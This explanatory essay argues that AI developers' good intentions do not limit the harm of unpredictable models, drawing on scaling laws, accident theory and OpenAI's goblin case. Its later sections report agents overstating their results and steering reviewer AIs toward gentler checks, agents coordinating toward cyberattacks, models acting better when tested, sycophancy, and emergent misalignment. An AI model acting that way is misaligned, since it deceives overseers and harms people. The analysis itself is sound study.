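# Why developers' good intentions do not limit what unpredictable AI systems do

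## How AI models are made, and what their developers can foresee

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their leaders often say that they take the dangers of the technology seriously, and they ask governments and the public to trust them partly for that reason. Trusting them means trusting both their motives (that they want a good outcome and tell the truth) and their knowledge (that they are right about what their systems will do). A company can have excellent motives and still be wrong about its own product, and how easily that happens depends on how AI models are made.

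Most of the systems in question are large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text. They can now also write software and operate other programs for a user. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them. Training sets these numbers in stages, and nobody picks them by hand.

### From raw text to a released product

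Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. The model receives a passage from an enormous collection and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes out of this "much simpler and less interpretable process". The developer's intentions have little influence at this stage beyond the choice of text and model size. The result is a base model, which will continue a legal brief or a string of insults with equal fluency.

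The next stages turn the base model into an assistant. OpenAI gave one of the more detailed public accounts of them in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it wrote after an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users. (Sycophancy is a model's habit of pleasing users even when doing so is untruthful or bad for them.) In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the base model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each response, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI wants the signals to capture whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published description of good behaviour, and whether users like it. The company also has to decide how much weight to give each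 signal, and it concedes that every signal "has its quirks".

Reinforcement learning is the developer's most direct way to shape a model's behaviour, but even there the developer has to express what it wants as a number. A company that wants an honest assistant must find something measurable to stand in for honesty. Training then changes the model's parameters in whatever way raises that number, which is one way models develop behaviour nobody intended.

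After training, the developer can add a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the model receives just before the user's input. The developer can write these instructions in ordinary language and change them overnight without retraining the model. OpenAI changed its system prompt one Sunday in April 2025 to reduce the model's flattery, then spent roughly 24 hours restoring the older model. But a model follows these instructions only as well as its training has taught it to. According to *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the advocacy group MIRI, Elon Musk tinkered with the system prompt of his company's model Grok without success and complained that the problems lay in the underlying model.

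Developers then run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI runs automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and has experienced staff talk to the model at length in sessions called "vibe checks". It also runs safety tests that can block a launch and that, in 2025, dealt mostly with malicious users. For its most capable models, it checks whether they could seriously help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Finally, it gives the new version to a small share of users in a trial. In the year after May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, each combining many small changes that staff had often tested separately. The developer's wishes again affect what it tests and whether it releases the model, but tests find only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to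 look for.

### Why parameters do not read like code

A bank's software might contain a line that blocks any withdrawal larger than the balance. Another programmer can find that line, work out what it does in every case, and change it. Ordinary software also surprises its developers, but someone can usually trace the fault to a place in the code.

A language model has no line of code that states a rule such as "do not flatter the user". GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that models of this type use about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process one token, often a fragment of a word, so GPT-3 needed about 350 billion operations per token. Anyone with the model's file can inspect each operation, but engineers have no general way to translate those numbers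 into rules. MIRI, which is arguing a case, says that modern AIs are "grown" by automated processes and that developers patch local faults by trial and error. Interpretability researchers are trying to recover the structure inside models. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists how well developers can look inside a model as one of the factors that determine whether they keep control of it.

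For now, developers learn about a model mostly by running it, and they cannot test every input. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) stressed that such models accept any input on any subject, so an entire area of competence can stay unknown until someone happens to type the right input. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on a version of GPT-3. Players found that they could get it to discuss any topic with suitable inputs.

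### What the scaling laws predict

Developers can predict one property of a model, its loss, well before training ends. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and developers average this over a large sample. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, and a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

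Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. In its simplest form the scaling law is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary), and N_c and α are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. The formula assumes ample data and a model trained until it stops improving. In their experiments, α was about 0.076 and N_c about 8.8 × 10^13. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. The gains are small but steady, and some of the trends in the paper held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

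The curve cannot fall to zero, because no predictor can guess human text perfectly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) therefore used a fuller version, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the value L cannot fall below, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and A, B, α and β are again fitted constants. A developer can use this version to work out how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text.

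Even this forecast has limits. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the fuller formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the predictions got worse as the gap in computing power widened. Trends over time can also break. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, found that since about February 2026 this loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. This does not contradict the scaling law, which relates loss to resources rather than dates, but a forecast for 2026 that extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong.

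### The dispute over emergent abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, but people care about particular things a model can do. Ganguli and colleagues, including Dario Amodei, compared the loss to a seasonal average of the weather, and a particular ability to the weather on a given day, which is harder to predict. Their clearest example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. They also pointed out that a predictable loss makes a large investment in training look safe, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to tell how the resulting model will affect its users.

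Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and listed dozens of examples. One was the Word in Context test, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design. That redesign proved unnecessary when Google's PaLM, built without it, beat chance after about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3.

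Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mainly from how answers are scored. Suppose a model's chance of getting a single token right rises gradually, and a sum counts as correct only if all five tokens of the answer are right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct sum is the single-token chance raised to the fifth power. At 50% per token the model gets 3% of sums right, at 80% it gets 33%, and at 95% it gets 77%, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump. When the researchers rescored the GPT-3 family's answers by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was gradual. They also tested the models on more questions and found that even the small ones scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted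 for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They granted that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, but pointed out that jumps also occur in classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice marking has a threshold of its own, and showed that one Google model's jumps vanished under a smoother score. Wei's team had also found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved while the scores stayed flat, but they could not use the loss to predict where the scores would rise sharply. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the Stanford paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

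The Stanford result helps developers foresee a model's abilities, but only to a limited extent. A smooth score is useful to someone who already knows which ability to watch and has built a graded test for it. In practice, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since a program that is nearly right may not run, and an attack on a computer network may need every step to succeed.

### Forecasting in 2025 and 2026

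Researchers have since become fairly good at tracking the broad trend. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses models' results to estimate how long each task would take a person, and finds that the length of task frontier models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every six months. For models released in 2025, that length was between 1 and 2.5 hours. Developers can plan around a figure like that, but they can't predict from it which tasks the next model will manage.

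Performance on particular tasks is harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this work, reports that better scoring removes some but not all of the irregularity, and that a model's loss tracks its abilities well as long as the pretraining data stay the same. But developers usually change their data from one generation to the next. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can also shift performance substantially with no change in pretraining.

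But the methods are improving. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses other early measurements instead of the loss to predict accuracy across an 18-fold increase in computation, with roughly half the error of earlier methods. Such predictions are useful for a benchmark the developer has already picked.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the start of a training run can be used to predict the rest. They gave 11 language models and a range of statistical methods the first 20% of each of 682 real runs, along with its settings and code. A score of 0 meant a forecast was no better than repeating the last known value, and 1 meant it was perfect. For the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. For the reward curves of reinforcement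 learning, the figures fell to 0.43 and 0.13. No method could reliably identify in advance which runs would fail.

These were public runs, and frontier developers, who have far better records of their own, may well forecast better. But the pattern is uncomfortable for them, because reinforcement learning is where they try hardest to make the model behave as they want. Even a perfect forecast of the reward would give only the future score, not what the model had learned to do to earn it. All of this work forecasts losses, rewards or results on chosen tasks, and none of it predicts whether a new model will flatter its users or conceal its mistakes.

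### The statements of 30 November 2026

Heads of several frontier developers have now raised the question of control. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that they spoke within hours of one another on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who want shared limits on superintelligence, warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks very small, but that the industry has to slow down enough to make them. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture",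 meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. Sacks was questioning motives, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with no model to sell, also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

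## The argument that sincerity does not limit risk

Many critics of frontier developers doubt that the companies' leaders mean what they say. Others accept that the leaders are sincere, in that they want to avoid harm and say what they believe, but still think the public is not much safer for it. A limit on risk is a ceiling on how bad the results can be, which is different from a lower average risk. A conscientious surgeon loses fewer patients than a careless one, but any patient can still die.

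### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer's intentions affect the outcome only through choices, such as what to reward in training, what to test and whether to release.
2. A choice reliably prevents a harm only if the developer foresees the harm or can undo it afterwards.
3. Frontier developers often can do neither.
4. Therefore their sincerity sets no ceiling on the harm their models may do.

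Premise 1 is hard to dispute, since developers' wishes affect a model's parameters only through means such as data and reward signals. Sincerity can also influence other people's choices, sometimes for the worse. For example, a regulator who believes a company means well may inspect it less.

Premise 2 is less secure, because people often guard against dangers they can't name. In a speech at the UN Security Council in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose work helped create deep learning, compared the present situation to a car speeding blindly into dense fog. A driver in fog can slow down without knowing what is on the road, and a developer who suspects only that something may go wrong can train a smaller model, keep it away from the internet, or not build it at all. So the premise has to cover vague foresight as well as precise foresight. But unless developers decide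 not to build the model, they still have to judge how much caution is enough, and that takes some of the knowledge they lack.

The previous section gave most of the evidence for premise 3, which showed that developers can forecast a model's loss far better than its behaviour. Some developers have also admitted the problem. MIRI quotes a 2023 statement by OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever that the company's alignment techniques relied on human supervision and would not scale to systems much smarter than people. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio described AI agents that had worked together towards goals nobody had specified, including cyberattacks.

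Developers can undo some harms but not others. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in about a day, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or reverse a death. The word "often" in premise 3 leaves room for the many harms that a developer can foresee or repair, and a sincere developer should do better with those than an insincere one.

### What the premises prove

People draw conclusions of different strengths from this argument. The most modest is that developers' sincerity does not guarantee safety. The premises fully support this conclusion, since a single unforeseen, irreversible harm is enough to establish it.

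A stronger conclusion is that sincerity lowers the risk only a little. The premises alone don't establish this, because they don't specify how much of the danger comes from harms that a decent company would fail to notice and fix. If most of the danger comes from harms it would notice and fix, sincerity lowers the risk a lot. The strongest conclusion, that sincerity is irrelevant, requires practically all of the danger to come from harms the company would not notice and fix.

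Some arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. Let q be the probability that a developer's leaders are sincere, a the risk of catastrophe if they are, and b the risk if they are not. The total risk is

R = qa + (1 − q)b = b − q(b − a)

The second form shows that raising q lowers the risk by the increase in q multiplied by the difference between b and a. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how the risk changes when q rises from 0.5 (a coin-toss) to 1 (complete certainty that the leaders are sincere).

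| Risk if sincere (a) | Risk if insincere (b) | Total risk at q = 0.5 | Total risk at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 15% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 2% | 15% | 8.5% | 2% |

Two people who agree entirely about the leaders' characters can therefore disagree about how much those characters matter, because they disagree about the gap between a and b. Proof of sincerity removes a fifth of the risk when a is 10% and more than three quarters when a is 2%. Even at q = 1, the risk does not fall below a.

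The premises help explain the size of that gap. Let u be the risk from harms nobody can foresee or undo, and f the risk from harms a developer could prevent by trying. For small probabilities, the total risk is roughly u + f. A developer who prevented nothing would have b = u + f, and one who prevented everything preventable would have a = u, so the gap would be f. With b at 15%, u would then be two thirds of the total risk in the middle row of the table, but only about an eighth in the bottom row. The gap between real companies is smaller than f, because insincere leaders still fear lawsuits and lost customers, and sincere ones still miss things they could have caught. However, sincere leaders may also pay for research that reduces u.

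Nobody has measured the difference in risk between more and less sincere developers, and comparing companies' records, the obvious method, is weak. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, acknowledges that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, but attributes this partly to luck. Luck is hard to rule out with so few records. A researcher would need nearly 700 company-years of records from each group to distinguish a 10% yearly rate of serious accidents from a 15% rate at the usual standards of evidence. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and most are young.

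The formula also covers only one developer. If five developers each carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10%. If one of them instead carried a 15% risk, the chance would rise to about 22%. These totals are somewhat too high, because the companies use similar methods and their failures would probably not be independent. Even so, the good faith of four developers does not limit what the fifth may do.

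### Trust in motives and trust in knowledge

In the formula, trusting a developer's motives means believing that q is high, and trusting its knowledge means believing that a is low. These beliefs need different evidence. An outsider can judge motives by looking at whether leaders have told the truth before or given up money for the sake of safety. Judging knowledge requires knowing how often the developer's predictions about its own models have come true. A perfect lie detector test could confirm that a chief executive wants a safe product, but it would not show whether the product is safe.

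Some inventors have been harmed by their own work despite having a strong motive to be careful. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recalls the Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier, who was killed in 1930 when his experimental engine exploded, and Thomas Midgley, who got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. Such stories are memorable because they are unusual, and they don't show how often a strong motive does prevent harm.

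Motives can also distort knowledge. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio admits that he minimised colleagues' warnings for years. He was not lying to anyone, but engaging in what he calls motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved. People who have devoted their careers to building AI because they think they can do it safely face the same temptation, so they may sincerely hold an estimate of *a* that is too low.

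The same MIRI site quotes Amodei putting the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. That figure covers the whole technology rather than Anthropic alone, and Amodei has since argued that the right choices can make the risks very small. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with bridge-building, where engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Even the 2% risk in the hopeful row of the table is about two thousand times that limit. A sincere developer can greatly reduce the risk and still leave far more than engineers in any other field would accept.

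### Merton, Perrow and the limits of trying hard

The underlying idea is much older than AI. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate acts so often have results that nobody intended. The causes he identified included ignorance and error, especially the assumption that what worked in the past will work again. He also described the "imperious immediacy of interest", where people want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider what else may follow. In other cases, people's basic values keep them from weighing the consequences at all, or a prediction changes the behaviour it predicts. People acting in good faith can produce unintended results in any of these ways. Merton also warned against assuming that unanticipated results are always undesirable, and some unexpected results in AI have been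 welcome to developers.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a similar idea into a theory of industrial disasters after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he attributes such disasters to two properties of a system. The first is complexity, which means that the system's parts can interact in ways its designers did not expect. The second is tight coupling, which means that there is little slack or delay between the parts, so one failure quickly sets off others. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, an occasional serious accident is inevitable however hard people try to prevent it, and in that sense "normal".

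*High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". According to his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by responding as their employer had trained them to. Over half the core melted, and all of it might have melted if someone had not arrived about two hours into the accident and seen the situation with fresh eyes.

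Adding safeguards may not solve the problem either. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, precautions add complexity and can create new types of accident, as when tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some dangerous systems, sharply scale them back, or redesign them so that failures cannot spread.

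Perrow's work supports the argument less than it first appears to. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one where "everyone tries very hard to play safe", and excludes most of the famous disasters from that category. At Fukushima, the operating company had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Perrow also blamed Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill on management failures. Even at Three Mile Island, staff at all levels did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. If carelessness causes most catastrophes, then leaders who care should prevent most of them, and the gap between a and b could be wide.

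Supporters of High Reliability Theory, a more hopeful rival to Perrow's theory, hold that an organisation can run dangerous systems safely through training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level. The systems engineer Nancy Leveson studies the same features of accidents as Perrow but is more confident that people can manage them. However, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the accidents and near misses of the American nuclear weapons system and found High Reliability Theory inadequate.

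AI models are complex in Perrow's sense, and the causes of their behavior are harder to trace than in any industrial plant. How tightly coupled they are depends on how people use them. A person usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, which leaves time to spot a mistake, but an agent that runs its own commands may take many actions before anyone checks. High reliability also depends on learning from experience, and a developer that replaces its model every few months gets little experience with each one.

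### Who holds the view today

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest version of this argument. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, also on their book's website, they write that it doesn't matter whether "good guys" or "bad guys" build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Their reason is that developers don't know how to give an AI the preferences they want: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." They point out that the operators at Chernobyl at least had a reactor that scientists understood in theory, and safety manuals, though they neglected them. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* adds that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe.

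If they are right, a and b are both close to 100% for superintelligence, and q drops out of the formula. But the numbered premises support this only with a further claim, that nobody can align a superintelligence with anything like present methods. Leike and Sutskever conceded much the same in their 2023 statement, but they also called for new scientific breakthroughs, and with those a could fall well below b. Even without such breakthroughs, sincerity could still affect whether anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it irrelevant to how a superintelligence turns out, but they think a company that feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to stop the race, so they evidently believe that a leader's choices matter before the building starts.

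Bengio puts more weight on competition. At the 2026 Copenhagen Summit, in remarks that the site CEOInterviews transcribed as *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, he said that the companies race fiercely "even when they’re led by people with goodwill", because any that held back would disappear. He is claiming that rivalry pushes a up towards b. In his speech to the Security Council, he instead called the race a product of the companies' own choices and said that they could slow down, though the public shouldn't count on it. The two statements don't fully agree, since a company that would really disappear if it held back has less of a choice than the speech implied. Both times, he concluded that the rules should come from outside the companies and bind all of them.

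In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Karpf, who has long analyzed the manifestos of technology executives, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. He still rejects industry self-regulation, mainly for two reasons. First, he argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat" to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and Amodei was not worried enough to delay. Second, he argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf compares this with effective altruism, which began with the aim of doing the most good and, in his telling, ended up justifying the purchase of a castle. He wants government to enforce the rules, and thinks the Federal Trade Commission could already do much more.

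Karpf's objection differs from MIRI's. Karpf worries that commercial pressure distorts good motives, which would be a problem even if Anthropic could predict its models perfectly. An admirer of Amodei could reply that a proposal may help the company that makes it and also be right. But that reply doesn't answer premise 3, because a leader whose motives were never distorted could still be wrong about the model.

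### Whether it is enough to know a system's aims

The main logical objection is that developers need less foresight than the argument implies. Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and reject this objection in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. People can't predict which move AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, will play next, but they can predict that the move will probably bring it closer to winning. If developers knew that their systems had good aims, they could likewise expect good results without predicting each step.

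Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that developers don't need to predict every output, only whether the system's behaviour will tend to stay within some acceptable set of outcomes. They deny that knowing the system's aims is an easier way to do this. They argue that if an aim is just a summary of what a system tends to do, learning the aim already requires predicting the behaviour. If an aim were instead something engineers wrote directly into the system, knowing it would solve the problem, but engineers have no way to write aims into the kind of AI that frontier developers train.

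A developer can easily be mistaken about the aims a system picks up in training. In the essay's hypothetical example, a robot learns to find a red square in a maze, and its trainers conclude that it has learned to solve mazes. When they let it out into the world with a pot of red paint, it paints the ground red, because it had learned to prefer red ground. Both aims led to the same behaviour in the maze, so the trainers could not tell from the robot's success there which one it had.

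Go is also an unusually easy case. The rules define winning exactly, so AlphaGo's designers could directly reward what they wanted, and the program could only place stones on a board. Developers of an assistant have to reward substitutes for what they want, and they may give the assistant access to email and a bank account.

The objection still improves the argument. It shows that premise 2 should require foresight about the kind of outcome, not the exact sequence of events. It also shows that premise 3 would no longer hold if researchers found a dependable way to check what a model had learned to aim at. A sincere developer could then rule out whole classes of harm, and the value of a would fall sharply.

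### The stronger claim that prediction is impossible

Some writers go further and claim that nobody will ever be able to make such predictions. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof by contradiction that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than themselves, even if they know its final goals. If you could predict every decision the system would make, you could make them all yourself. You would then be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter.

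The proof assumes a system smarter than the person predicting it, and it counts only exact, unfailing prediction of particular actions. The numbered argument requires neither assumption, and the second assumption makes the result less alarming than it sounds. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can predict the outcome of the game very well, and safety depends on predicting outcomes.

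Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a different proof, by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), which does concern outcomes. It relies on a result in computer science, known as the halting problem, that no single procedure can decide for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose an AI runs an arbitrary program and starts hurting people if that program stops. A procedure that could judge the safety of every possible AI would have to judge this one, which would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

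But as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, the same reasoning proves that no procedure can decide whether every program behaves like a calculator, and people build reliable calculators anyway. A developer needs to check only one system, and can design it to be easier to check. They also argue that checking even one system may be impossible if it is highly intelligent. Such a system could run any simple safety test on itself and so learn the result of its own deliberation before deliberating, which they think no intelligent being can do with certainty. They admit that they can't prove that last step from first principles. Their argument also concerns certainty, whereas an engineer would accept a very small chance of failure.

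The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes another impossibility claim in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He argues that any set of test results is consistent with infinitely many aims. A model that always tells the truth and one that will tell the truth only until it gains power over humanity would give the same answers until then. The logic is correct, but it applies to all knowledge from experience. Every bridge that has stood so far is also consistent with the hypothesis that it will collapse next week, and engineers have good physical reasons to dismiss that. Arvan's point is more troubling for AI because developers have no comparable theory, and because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. This is a serious gap in present knowledge, but Arvan has not shown that it is permanent.

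The argument does not need any of these proofs. Premise 3 holds if developers often fail to foresee what their current models do, even if someone learns to predict model behavior in twenty years. And if prediction were impossible, sincere leaders would have a strong reason not to build the system.

### A test for governance mechanisms

A rule that works only against dishonest developers addresses q and leaves a where it was. To find out whether a governance mechanism also protects against honest error, meaning harm caused by a developer who meant well and was wrong about its system, one can ask four questions:

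1. Who must notice the problem?
2. Who must disclose it?
3. Who can act on it?
4. Does the mechanism still work if the developer is honest but wrong?

A law that punishes companies for hiding known dangers relies on developers to notice dangers and disclose them so that the government can act. Such a law may work well against a developer that lies, but it does nothing when a developer has sincerely concluded that its model is safe, because that developer has no known danger to hide.

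Giving the first task to an outsider helps only if the outsider can notice more. Perrow recounts that federal safety inspectors, who had no product to sell, declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a gas leak there sent about 100 people to hospital. The inspectors returned after the leak, called the plant an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company.

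## How training produces behaviour that nobody intended

Developers often fail to foresee what a model will do, and much of the reason is how training turns their wishes into behaviour. A developer chooses a reward or a set of examples with a sensible aim, but the model learns something extra or something else entirely. This can happen in at least three ways. The reward signal may measure a stand-in for what the developer wants. Behaviour that is rewarded in one setting may spread to others. And if the developer reuses the model's outputs as training data, any habit in them may grow stronger. All three contributed to a small, silly fault in ChatGPT, which OpenAI traced in unusual detail.

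### The goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

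A few months later GPT-5.4 used the words even more, and staff looked at where they were turning up. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for it, and one of the choices was "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses gives the relative rate for each group:

- Nerdy responses: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7
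- all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

The first figure is about 78 times the second, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other.

Nerdy's system prompt explained part of the gap, since it told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It didn't explain why mentions kept rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to help compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI had wanted to reward playfulness, but the signal also tended to reward mentions of creatures.

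Even a slight preference of this kind can have a large effect. A common form of reinforcement learning penalises the model for drifting too far from where it started. At the ideal end point of such training, the odds of one response over another have grown by a factor of

e^(δ/β)

where δ is the difference between the two rewards and β sets the strength of the penalty. If δ is half of β, the odds rise by about 65%. If the developer starts the next round from the resulting model and uses the same reward, they rise by another 65%, and after four rounds they are more than seven times what they were. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how a preference too weak to notice in one model could become hard to miss a few models later.

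OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared without it. Staff found that the rate of mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, and nothing in reinforcement learning confines a change to the setting where the reward was applied. Responses without the prompt probably started from a much lower rate, so the increase per response was smaller, but they made up 97.5% of what ChatGPT wrote.

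The habit also fed on itself. OpenAI reused some of the text that models wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for the supervised fine-tuning of later models. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs had a legitimate reason to be there.)

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and the company resorted to a written instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning creatures unless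 they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

The fault is good evidence of how training produces unintended behaviour. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, nobody at the company wanted them, and they were harmless, so nobody had much reason to hide them. OpenAI's account doesn't include the strictest test of the cause, which would be to train two models that differed only in the Nerdy reward. But the audit of the reward, the parallel rise in mentions without the prompt, and the contents of the fine-tuning data all suggest that the reward was the cause.

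The case is much weaker evidence about severity. A "little goblin" does no damage, so the company had little reason to hurry, and it would surely have investigated a 175% rise in dangerous medical advice sooner. But few habits are as easy to search for as a single word. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes one that has no keyword to search for. AI agents sometimes write up their work so persuasively that reviewers believe the agents have accomplished something they haven't. When the agents launch other AIs to review the work, they sometimes give instructions that lead to a gentler review. The essay tentatively attributes this to a general tendency, picked up in training, to downplay problems.

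### From bad advice to bad character

Researchers have also shown that training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on moral questions. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave stereotypically malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

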